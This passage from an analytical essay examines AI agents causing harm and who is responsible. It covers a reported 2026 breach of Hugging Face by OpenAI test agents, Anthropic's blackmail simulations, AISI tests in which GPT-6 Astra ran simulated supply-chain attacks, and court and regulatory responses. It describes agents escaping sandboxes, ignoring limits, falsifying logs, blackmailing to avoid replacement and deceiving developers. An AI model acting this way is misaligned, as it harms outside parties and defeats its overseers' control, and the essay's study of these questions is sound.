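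It is unclear what the 50% measures, since it can't be a probability and nobody has a scale of distance from takeover. The most sensible interpretation is that about half of what a takeover would need was present. The agents escaped confinement, organised themselves in large numbers, ignored limits that their own reasoning mentioned, and reported nothing. But they were halfway to a takeover only if the remaining requirements are as easy to meet as these were.

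The breach lacked important ingredients of the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents had any aim beyond getting a passing score and helping other agents get theirs. When Hugging Face cancelled the passwords they had stolen, some of the remaining agents wrote that they would wait, and one guessed that the service was overloaded. Carlsmith's argument also needs a system that people fail to correct, but here the defenders caught the agents, and OpenAI could shut down the model.

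Cotra could reply that people who wait for all the ingredients will be too late, and that the missing ones may come with more capable models. She would also be right that the breach removes a reason for complacency, since before July someone could reasonably doubt that agents would organise an attack nobody had asked for. Her conclusion that this might be our last clear warning is weaker, because it depends on a forecast that agents will get better at hiding their actions faster than people get better at uncovering them. The investigation is some evidence against that forecast, since a few people with good access reconstructed most of the attack in six days.

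### Ordered, merely unprevented, or forbidden

The two readings disagree about whether OpenAI told the agents to carry out the breach, merely failed to stop them, or had forbidden it.

In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, because the agents were seeking information, not trying to cause damage. But the August reports contradict the claim that they didn't know they were hacking. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra".

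Nobody ordered the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw in their assigned program, and that any other approach would fail the test. This didn't quite forbid attacking other companies, but it ruled out doing so as a way to pass. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls also blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got round them through a previously unknown flaw.

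The agents carried out the attack even though it was forbidden. Higgins argues that either the agents had permission to reach the site or the guardrails were badly built. The guardrails were badly built, but that doesn't help his argument, because the agents still broke in. He also relies on a remark by OpenAI's Michael Dalton that agents "are bounded by the privileges they can obtain", but this is a weak limit on agents that are good at obtaining privileges.

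Hiltzik says OpenAI deliberately disabled guardrails that would have prevented the hack, to see what would happen. He is right that OpenAI disabled its filters, and Wijk and colleagues think these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI switched them off to measure hacking skill, and it left the sandbox on.

Two parts of the story are less clear-cut. In May, the agents left notes in the store using the login OpenAI had given them, so they did not have to break in. OpenAI had not planned for this, but had not prevented it. Once agents were on the board, other agents gave them assignments, which they may have taken as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in other settings.

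Training complicates the word "forbidden" more than either of these does. An owner who says "no" whenever the dog takes a sausage, but then lets the dog eat it, teaches the dog to steal despite forbidding it. OpenAI accidentally did something similar, on a scale too large for anyone to monitor. The result is still misalignment by Shah and colleagues' broad definition.

### The quarrel over "civilizations"

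Patel retold the two reports in an essay called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. According to Olson, he speculated about the frustration the agents "felt", called the end of a run a form of "death", described a "conspiracy" in which some agents "sacrificed" themselves, and compared two coordinators to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. She thinks such language encourages people to imagine motives and a society before anyone has shown that they exist, and draws attention away from OpenAI's failures. Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" when the behaviour is hard to understand without it.

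They are partly arguing past each other, because some of Patel's words imply full agency and others need only the thin kind.

| The claim in human terms | What the records support |
|---|---|
| The agents felt excitement or frustration | They produced text such as "OH MY GOD!", which says little about feeling |
| They built a civilisation | Message formats, mailboxes and signatures spread from agent to agent, and a few coordinators assigned work to many others |
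| Some sacrificed themselves | Some ran experiments that would probably end their run and fail their task, because the results would help other agents |
| Agents died | Their runs ended |
| They conspired | They shared plans for getting a pass by means that the instructions excluded |
| They knew the attack was out of bounds | They wrote that it was, and carried on |

The last two claims remain almost unchanged. The table removes feeling, mortality and society, none of which is needed to explain the attack or to worry about the next one.

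Olson goes too far in the other direction when she objects even to the word "wanted". Agents that had the correct answers spent days trying to disguise how they had got them, because they believed an examiner would read their logs. Someone who refuses to say "believed" will need another word for whatever in the agents made them act as though the examiner existed. Thin agency is enough for a false belief like this, because a system can plan with a wrong model of the world.

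Olson compares Patel to a scientist who describes a virus as scheming, but a virus does not change its behavior according to what it predicts an examiner will read. Her criticism of attributing emotion to the agents is fairer. She quotes Patel quoting an agent: "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice." In the longer excerpt that Wijk and colleagues print, the agent's "gut" is against throwing away its remaining budget, but the agent does so anyway for the sake of "continuity and fairness". A reader who took the agent's words literally would therefore get its feelings backwards from the shortened quotation.

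She may also be right that talk of rogue agents makes people forget who ran the test, but she offers no evidence. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors made a similar complaint about "misattributed" agency in their 2023 statement. At least one critic has described the agents in very human terms and still blamed the companies.

### A critic who accepts both readings

David Futrelle published his essay in *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, on 14 September. He tells readers to "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively", and doesn't think the two are in tension. He accepts that the agents escaped OpenAI's control, quotes Cotra's warning with approval, and portrays the companies as evasive, saying they "came forward" late or were "forced to acknowledge" what had happened.

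He lists other incidents from the same summer. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its agents hacked other organisations, and Meta had disclosed one. OpenAI's agents had also hacked a German wiki and got into RubyGems, a large library of shared code. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, while OpenAI called their actions "benign". These incidents are further evidence that the Hugging Face breach was not an outlier. They also support the companies' critics, since several firms let the same kind of thing happen.

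Futrelle is also careful with language, writing that the agents "are not living beings and can't actually feel excitement" but can certainly act as if they do. He is less careful with the facts of the attack. He writes that all 1,200 agents planned the hack and then attempted a cover-up, but about 700 took part, and most of the log falsification was meant for the test's examiner and had begun before the attack.

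He can consistently fear the agents and blame the companies, because what is dangerous and who is responsible are separate questions. The usual objection to extinction warnings, that they serve the companies, doesn't apply to him because he concludes that the companies need much stricter control. He gives less support for the size of the danger, relying heavily on worried insiders, including an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The breach is evidence that agents can escape control for a few days, but concluding that they could cause extinction still requires an argument like Carlsmith's.

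### The two-question test, link by link

If both readings are true, they may still apply to different stages of the breach. The two-question test can be put to each.

| Link in the chain | Would more careful people have avoided it with the same system? | Would the same people have avoided it with a different system? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks in the test | Partly: its makers had warned that some might be impossible, but it is hard to tell which | Yes, with agents that reported they were stuck |
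| The message board | Yes, by giving each agent a separate store | Yes |
| Training that rewarded workarounds | Partly: OpenAI was repairing faulty exercises and missed these | The question doesn't apply, because training is what makes the system |
| The alarms of 27 June and 5 July | Yes | Yes, since nothing would have set them off |
| The escape to the internet | Not by knowing about the flaw, but yes by cutting off a store that agents had already broken into twice | Yes |
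| Joining the attack | Yes, if somebody had been monitoring the agents' reasoning as they worked | Yes, with agents that declined, as one did |
| A week without detection | Yes | Yes, if any agent had raised the alarm |

Most answers are yes in both columns, as they were for the table saw. The people account is strongest on the alarms, because staff already had the facts and didn't need to foresee anything. It is weakest on the escape, because nobody can be expected to know about an undiscovered flaw. The row on training shows that the two columns are less independent than they look. More careful people at an earlier stage would have built a different system, so even a defect in the machine is also a failure by its makers.

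Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the first column as support, because they recommend giving each system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does. The events of May and June fit less well with their hope that companies will learn from small failures. The failures were small and visible, and OpenAI had good reason to learn from them, but it restarted its tests anyway. Carlsmith's expectation that people would not act on early warnings fits those two months better, though OpenAI did respond on a large scale after July.

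OpenAI's follow-up experiment is relevant to the second column and to El Louadi's claim that alignment difficulties are highly tractable. When the company ran a similar test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Any careful tester could have made that change, so the result supports both El Louadi and the people account. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and they don't show that the change would have eliminated the problem. If participation in the attack had fallen by a factor of 100, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. The agent that found the exposed passwords posted them for everyone, so a few agents might still have got in, although more slowly. OpenAI had also been correcting cheating throughout training, yet its reviews found that cheating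 increased over the runs that led to the breach.

It is harder to say how much the choice of model mattered. The persistent research model supplied about 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, but OpenAI withheld some of the figures on the agents it launched. If 95% of all those agents also ran on the research model, then agents running on the two models joined the attack at the same rate. Measuring the effect of the model would require giving different models the same instructions in the same environment and comparing what they do.

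## Experiments that keep the instructions fixed and change the model

Suppose a driver types an address into her satnav and arrives at the right door. The next day she borrows her neighbour's satnav and types the same address from the same starting point, and it directs her into a river. She typed the same thing both times, so her instructions can't explain the difference. Something in the neighbour's satnav, perhaps an old map, is a cause of the accident.

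Researchers can compare AI models in the same way. If the same people give the same instructions in the same setting, and the harm varies with the model, something in the model is a cause of the harm. Such an experiment tests whether the same people would have avoided the harm with a different system, which is the second question in the two-question test.

The satnav is a cause of the accident, but so is the driver, who could have looked up. An old map is also a defect of competence, so a difference between two models doesn't by itself show that either is misaligned. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes a model's propensity to do something, meaning its tendency to try, from its capability to do it. A model that does little harm may be well behaved or may lack the ability to do more.

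Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which other researchers set models to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues object that the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacks, when these might simply have been bad moves, but they accept the charge against o3. The two models had the same opponent and the same task, so the gap between 74% and 8% comes from the models, whatever went on inside them. Because the figures count attempts, they are better evidence of propensity than a count of successful hacks would be.

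### Sixteen office assistants

The best-known experiments of this kind are Anthropic's simulations of June 2025. Anthropic placed 16 models, from developers that included OpenAI, Google and Meta, in fictional companies. Each model could read its company's emails and act without asking anyone. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the exercise as a stress test.

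Anthropic had already described one such scenario in the document it published with its Claude 4 models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in *Agentic Misalignment*. In the scenario, emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude Opus 4 and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic extended the tests to 16 models, the highest blackmail rate was 96%. Some models also leaked defence blueprints, and in the most extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, but sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals ethically.

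The researchers took the similar behaviour of different companies' models as a sign of a fundamental risk. The argument from fixed instructions supports this less than one might expect, because it relies on models behaving differently under the same instructions. If sixteen models all misbehave, they may share a defect, or the scenario may be pushing them all the same way.

Anthropic said that it had deliberately limited the models' choices in this scenario. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the researchers also acknowledged in the supplementary materials that the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. So the 96% blackmail rate is not a forecast of how often office software will blackmail people.

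They propose a useful check for experiments that give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a set of maths problems and shutting itself down when told to. The experimenters could tell the model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see how often it wavers. If it wavers as often over desserts as over being switched off, the experimenters have found a model that handles conflicting instructions badly, and the result would seem frightening because of the shutdown scenario they chose.

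The simulations still count against one simple version of the denial claim, that a model does harm only when somebody tells it to, because nobody in the simulated office asked for blackmail. But a critic can reply that the emails contained such a heavy hint that the model was finishing the experimenters' story. An experiment with a weaker hint, and with models that respond differently to it, would be more persuasive.

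### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published such an experiment on 28 September 2026. Before OpenAI publicly released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, AISI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers prompted the models to complete a test of hacking skill. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no attack touched a real system. The testers switched off the filters that normally block Astra from such activity, so they could see what it would attempt.

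Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three models completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside the test. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use, so that it reaches them through a source they trust. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

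The Institute then tried stricter instructions that limited the models to a list of local systems. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Clearer instructions therefore seem to help, as the people account predicts, but they didn't stop the behaviour entirely.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. More careful people could have made a difference here, because a person who read the request could have refused it.

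The gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be luck. If the Institute had run each model only 48 times, for example, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks by one model and 3 by the other. Two equally dangerous models would differ by that much in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons.

Capability is a more serious rival explanation. The headline figure includes only completed attacks, and Astra is the most capable of the three models, so it may have completed attacks that the others would have attempted and failed. The Institute's earlier work on cheating somewhat supports this. The Decoder reports that all five models in that study tried to get round the rules of hacking tests: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs, Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview in 9.1% and 7.8%. By that measure, Sol and GPT-5.5 were almost equally inclined to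 break rules, but only Sol completed any supply-chain attacks.

However, the Institute found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate, which is closer to measuring how often it tries. Whether a model tries more often or only succeeds more often makes little difference to the victim. If two models are equally willing to attack but one is five times as likely to succeed, replacing the weaker with the stronger produces five times as many successful attacks with the same instructions.

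### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the reverse order. Its documentation describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks in simulation and flagged the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security firm Socket, gives the exact counts.

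| Model | Completed supply-chain attacks (simulated hacking test) | Cheating in earlier hacking tests | Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 11.4% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 12.6% | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | no figure | 34 |

Astra was flagged 34 times, or about once in every 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times, or about once in every 740. These were ordinary coding jobs rather than dramatic scenarios about adultery, so they give a better idea of how often such behaviour occurs in everyday work. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read people's Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get past a safeguard on a live system. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, though it had fewer flags overall.

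Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI mostly measured conduct in routine work, while the Institute measured it in a hacking test that gave the model a reason to attack outsiders, and a model's conduct in one setting may not predict its conduct in the other. Both organisations found that the choice of model made a large difference, which is enough to support the argument from fixed instructions. But they disagree about which model is safer, so a single test can't establish a model's general level of misalignment.

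OpenAI had a commercial interest in its result. The Institute had no product to sell, but it set out to test for this type of attack because of recent incidents. It says assessors also need to spot failures that earlier models never showed.

### An accident at the Institute

One of those incidents happened in the Institute's own tests. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, to compare the networks. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison notes that most of the reported incidents came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI describes two unsanctioned actions by Sol.

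In one case an agent proposed a booby-trapped change to somebody's software, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. The Institute stressed that it had never instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", because the Institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. The testers named some systems as out of scope but, according to OpenAI, also failed to tell the agents explicitly how they could and couldn't use the open internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that faulty configurations led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no permitted solution. The Institute accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

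All of that explains why an attack was possible, but not why one model caused most of the incidents when the models took part in the same exercise. This is another comparison between models under fixed instructions, this time with real targets. It needs some caution, because one persistent agent can cause several incidents in a single run. Still, anyone who blames the missing safeguards has to explain the difference between the models.

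### Models that detect a test

The Institute considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have noticed signs that its world was simulated and behaved differently as a result. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Simulation awareness could bias the results in either direction. A model that has learned to look good in tests would behave better in them than elsewhere, while one that treats the simulation as a game might attack more freely than it would against real developers.

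The second possibility weakens the conclusion about the real world. If Astra attacked only when it recognised the simulation, and recognised it more often than Sol did, the two models would differ in how well they spot a test and perhaps not in how they treat real people. The difference would still lie in the model, but it would no longer be a reason to expect Astra to attack real people.

The Institute's accident is some evidence against this comforting interpretation, because the developers in it were real. It isn't decisive, since an agent that knew it was taking a test may have assumed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. But an agent that makes this mistake on a government server can still do damage there, and agents can get into such servers. In the week before the Astra results appeared, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the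 country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. After reviewing Astra's transcripts alongside earlier incidents, the Institute concluded only that it was possible the model could attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

### Readers who see motives in text

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Summerfield and his co-authors all worked at the Institute when they wrote it. The early reports on apes were exciting, such as one that a chimpanzee called Washoe had signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes, analysed videos of Nim signing. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim, and that much of Nim's signing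 looked like repeated requests for food that continued until he got it.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in the research on scheming: anecdotes with no count of how often the behavior occurs, missing control conditions, vague theories, and words such as "pretending" that imply that the model has a mind. They suspect that many of the researchers are inclined to find scheming because they belong to a close-knit community that already fears the worst from AI. They still think the risk deserves to be taken seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

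The Astra tests came out more than a year later and meet several of these demands. The Institute counted outcomes across repeated runs, compared three models and varied the instructions. The argument from fixed instructions also doesn't depend on the models' motives, because the outcome is simply whether a run ends with malicious code in somebody's project. Unconscious prompting can't easily explain the gap either, since all three models faced the same type of scenario and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack.

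Keeping the instructions fixed does not fully answer the objection, because a more capable model may be better at guessing what sort of story it is in and playing its part. The simulated world also reacts to what each model does, so two models can face different situations after the first few steps.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster. His willingness to break kneecaps on stage reveals little about him and doesn't predict what he will do after the play. This is a good reason not to infer a stable character from a few dramatic transcripts, but it is reassuring only while the model's actions stay within a fiction. The agents in the Institute's accident were connected to the real internet and tried to deceive people who had not agreed to take part in a performance.

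Summerfield and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may only partly reflect the process that produces its answers, and OpenAI now says that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading it. The counts of what the models did would still hold even if none of their written reasoning reflected that process.

### People trained the models

A defender of the people account can accept all these results and point out that models don't train themselves. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement over Sol to changes ranging from the data in early training to how it graded the model's behaviour later. A defect in the model is also its makers' doing, as in the Hugging Face breach.

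This is correct, and the experiments can't refute it, because changing the model also changes many human decisions. But OpenAI was trying to build a model that stayed within its scope, and its own tests suggested that it had succeeded. The Institute then tested Astra in a different setting and found more unsanctioned attacks than before. OpenAI chose the training, but it didn't choose this result and probably didn't expect it. Carlsmith expects developers to have this kind of difficulty with power-seeking. A supply-chain attack in a test falls far short of seizing power, but here too a developer's best efforts in one setting didn't carry over to another.

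### What is left of the denial claim

Models given the same request did very different things, and in some cases one did what the request had excluded. Some critics defend the denial claim by saying that AI only does what people tell it to, but that defence now looks untenable. The hospital manager believed the same thing when she insisted that somebody must have typed the instruction.

The denial claim, that AI systems won't be an independent source of catastrophe, can still be defended in a more careful form, since nothing in these experiments came close to a catastrophe. A critic can say that such behaviour will stay small, or that people will keep catching it, but that is a prediction and needs its own evidence. The Institute expects OpenAI's standard safeguards to block the behaviour it saw. It also recommends sandboxes and monitoring, but warns that these may become less reliable as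 models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

These experiments don't test the ranking claim, because none of them measured how much harm people would do on purpose with the same models. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model is less dangerous if it can scheme but has no tendency to, since "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do". But a perfectly obedient model would still have helped GTG-1002, even though it would score zero on unrequested attacks.

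The experiments strengthen the responsibility claim because developers now know the risk. A company whose model launched unrequested attacks in 29.2% of a government's simulated runs will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a real attack.

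## Who answers in law when an AI agent does harm

A court can decide who pays for a harm without deciding whether the AI system that caused it was an agent in any sense, so the responsibility claim is much easier to write into law than the denial claim or the ranking claim. The case lawyers cite most often concerns a refund of a few hundred dollars.

### A chatbot's advice about a funeral

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight on the day Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was wrong, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer made clear. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week.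 Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

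The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's summary of Air Canada's argument, though people often quote them as the airline's own. The actual argument was, if anything, worse, because taken literally it would also have freed Air Canada from answering for its human staff. Employers have had to answer for what their staff do at work for centuries.

Rivers did not decide that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes. He asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. The airline couldn't say why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. (The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, but the decision says C$1,630.36, so a human slip in arithmetic seems to have cost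 Moffatt ten dollars.)

The decision doesn't bind other courts. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about tools that companies had programmed in advance. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to know to decide the case. His reasoning would apply equally to a list of stored answers and to a system that makes plans, so the case is no evidence about what AI systems can do.

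### The defence that California removed

In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, a bill that bars the kind of defence Air Canada had tried. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

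The California Senate's summary of the bill, *AB 316* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), says there were no examples of defendants using this defence successfully. It cites Moffatt's case as an attempt to use it, and repeats a press report that attributes Rivers's words to the airline. One of the bill's sponsors did not want to wait decades while companies tried out new legal theories in court. The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1.

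The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because it leaves other defences available. Two business groups had worried that defendants would be unable to present any evidence about their AI, but under the final text defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to control the heating in its flats. In a cold week the agent concludes that one flat is empty and turns off the heating to save money. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing the neighbour below $50,000 of damage. The agency can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the pipe had already cracked, that the neighbour ignored the dripping for three days, that the agent's developer knew about such behaviour and kept quiet, or that no reasonable agency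 would have expected this to happen. If a jury puts 10% of the fault on the neighbour, he can recover $45,000, and the agency and the developer can argue about their shares.

The law is limited because AB 316 still allows a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, even though it bars the company from arguing that the agent acted by itself. In the cases that worry Carlsmith, the two defences are nearly the same, because it is hard to foresee that a system will misbehave after behaving well in every reasonable test. The law should therefore work best against kinds of harm that have already happened, since each published incident makes similar ones easier to foresee.

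### The FTC chairman's view

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On 25 September 2026 he told an audience in Austin that he would resist describing AI agents as things that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He said that companies had sometimes described their systems as beyond human control, but that audit trails, the logs of what a system did, showed the systems carrying out instructions.

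Ferguson is right that companies should answer for their agents. But he supports this with a factual claim that he doesn't need and that the best-documented case contradicts. Agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote in their logs that nobody had authorised the break-in. The claim could also backfire. If a company is liable because its agent followed instructions, a company whose agent ignored them has a defence. AB 316 avoids this problem by barring the defence that the agent acted by itself, even if it did.

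Ferguson's argument also leaves open which people are responsible, because it blames whoever gave the instruction. In the incidents that summer, the developers were running the agents themselves, so they had given the instructions. When a customer gives the instruction, the argument makes the customer responsible, and Ferguson has taken that position before. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson dissented two years ago when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought the agency should not punish a developer because other people might use a general tool to deceive, and under his chairmanship it cancelled the order. The two positions are consistent, but together they offer less protection against developers than the Austin speech suggests.

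Five days after the speech, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC had begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year. The investigation also covers METR, which both companies had used to examine safety incidents with their agents. On 14 October the FTC sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas for evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

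On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

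The European Commission is also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. It wrote to both companies in October and may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg report. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. The Act makes exceptions for research, and the companies will presumably point out that their agents were taking tests, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk.

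### Why consumer law reaches further than hacking law

A company can violate consumer law without intending harm. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit, or as deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. Because neither test depends on intent, the agency wants the marketing materials as well as the incident reports. If a company advertised its agents as safe while its own logs showed otherwise, it could face a deception claim even if everyone there meant well.

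The FTC still has to find injured consumers, but the agents mostly broke into company and government systems. A disclosure OpenAI made in September may help. The company said that its agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that it had found 53 cases involving images that people had uploaded. Several US states have sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is.

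The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a violation requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer without permission. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents, although he agrees that what agents do is not independent of their creators. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish had raised the same question in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) in August, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures.

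The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. When an agent does it, the agent comes closest to having intended the break-in, because it chose the method, but a court cannot convict software. A court can convict a company, but a company's intent ordinarily comes from the people who work for it, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. So an act that would be a felony if a person did it may leave nobody criminally liable when an agent does it.

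Someone can be liable for harm without having committed a crime. If a farmer's bull breaks through a fence and tramples the neighbour's greenhouse, the farmer may have to pay for the damage, but he hasn't committed burglary. Dropping the requirement of intent from hacking law would be unwise, because it would make a criminal of anyone whose faulty script connected to the wrong server. Hacking law fits the GTG-1002 campaign much better, because its operators meant to break in. It could also apply to a company whose staff learned that their agents were attacking someone and let them continue.

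### Whether "rogue" is an alibi

Many critics think that calling an agent "rogue" excuses the company that built it. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objects to OpenAI's statement that its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have", because it puts the responsibility on the agents. Salon similarly complains that companies take the credit when a model does well on a benchmark but talk about AI as a force of nature when a model hacks somebody.

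This seems right to me as a criticism of public relations. But blaming the AI protects a company only if the people who could punish the company accept the excuse, and so far they have not. Air Canada lost when it tried this argument, California has banned it, and the chairman of the FTC has promised to resist it.

Those who talk of rogue AI often want developers punished more severely, too. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* says that OpenAI's models "went rogue" and that a human who did the same would be criminally liable. Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* would let the government order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. The 2023 pause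 letter had also asked for liability. (For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 75 times Lieu and Moran's.)

The companies' own calls for regulation are weaker evidence against the charge. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies again called for tighter guardrails on 30 November and pointed to their own decisions to pause testing and releases. But a company can want guardrails without wanting to pay for the damage it does, and it may hope to influence the rules.

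However, warnings about misalignment make a company's legal position worse. An executive who has said in public that his product could escape human control will have trouble convincing a jury that he never foresaw it. Salon comes close to this point when it takes the executives at their word and asks when they should be blamed for switching the systems on. It compares them to a man who releases the brakes of a cable car at the top of a San Francisco hill without knowing where the track goes. If the car crashed into a building, people would blame the man rather than the car. This is a good argument for the responsibility claim, but it works only because a cable car with its brakes off is dangerous.

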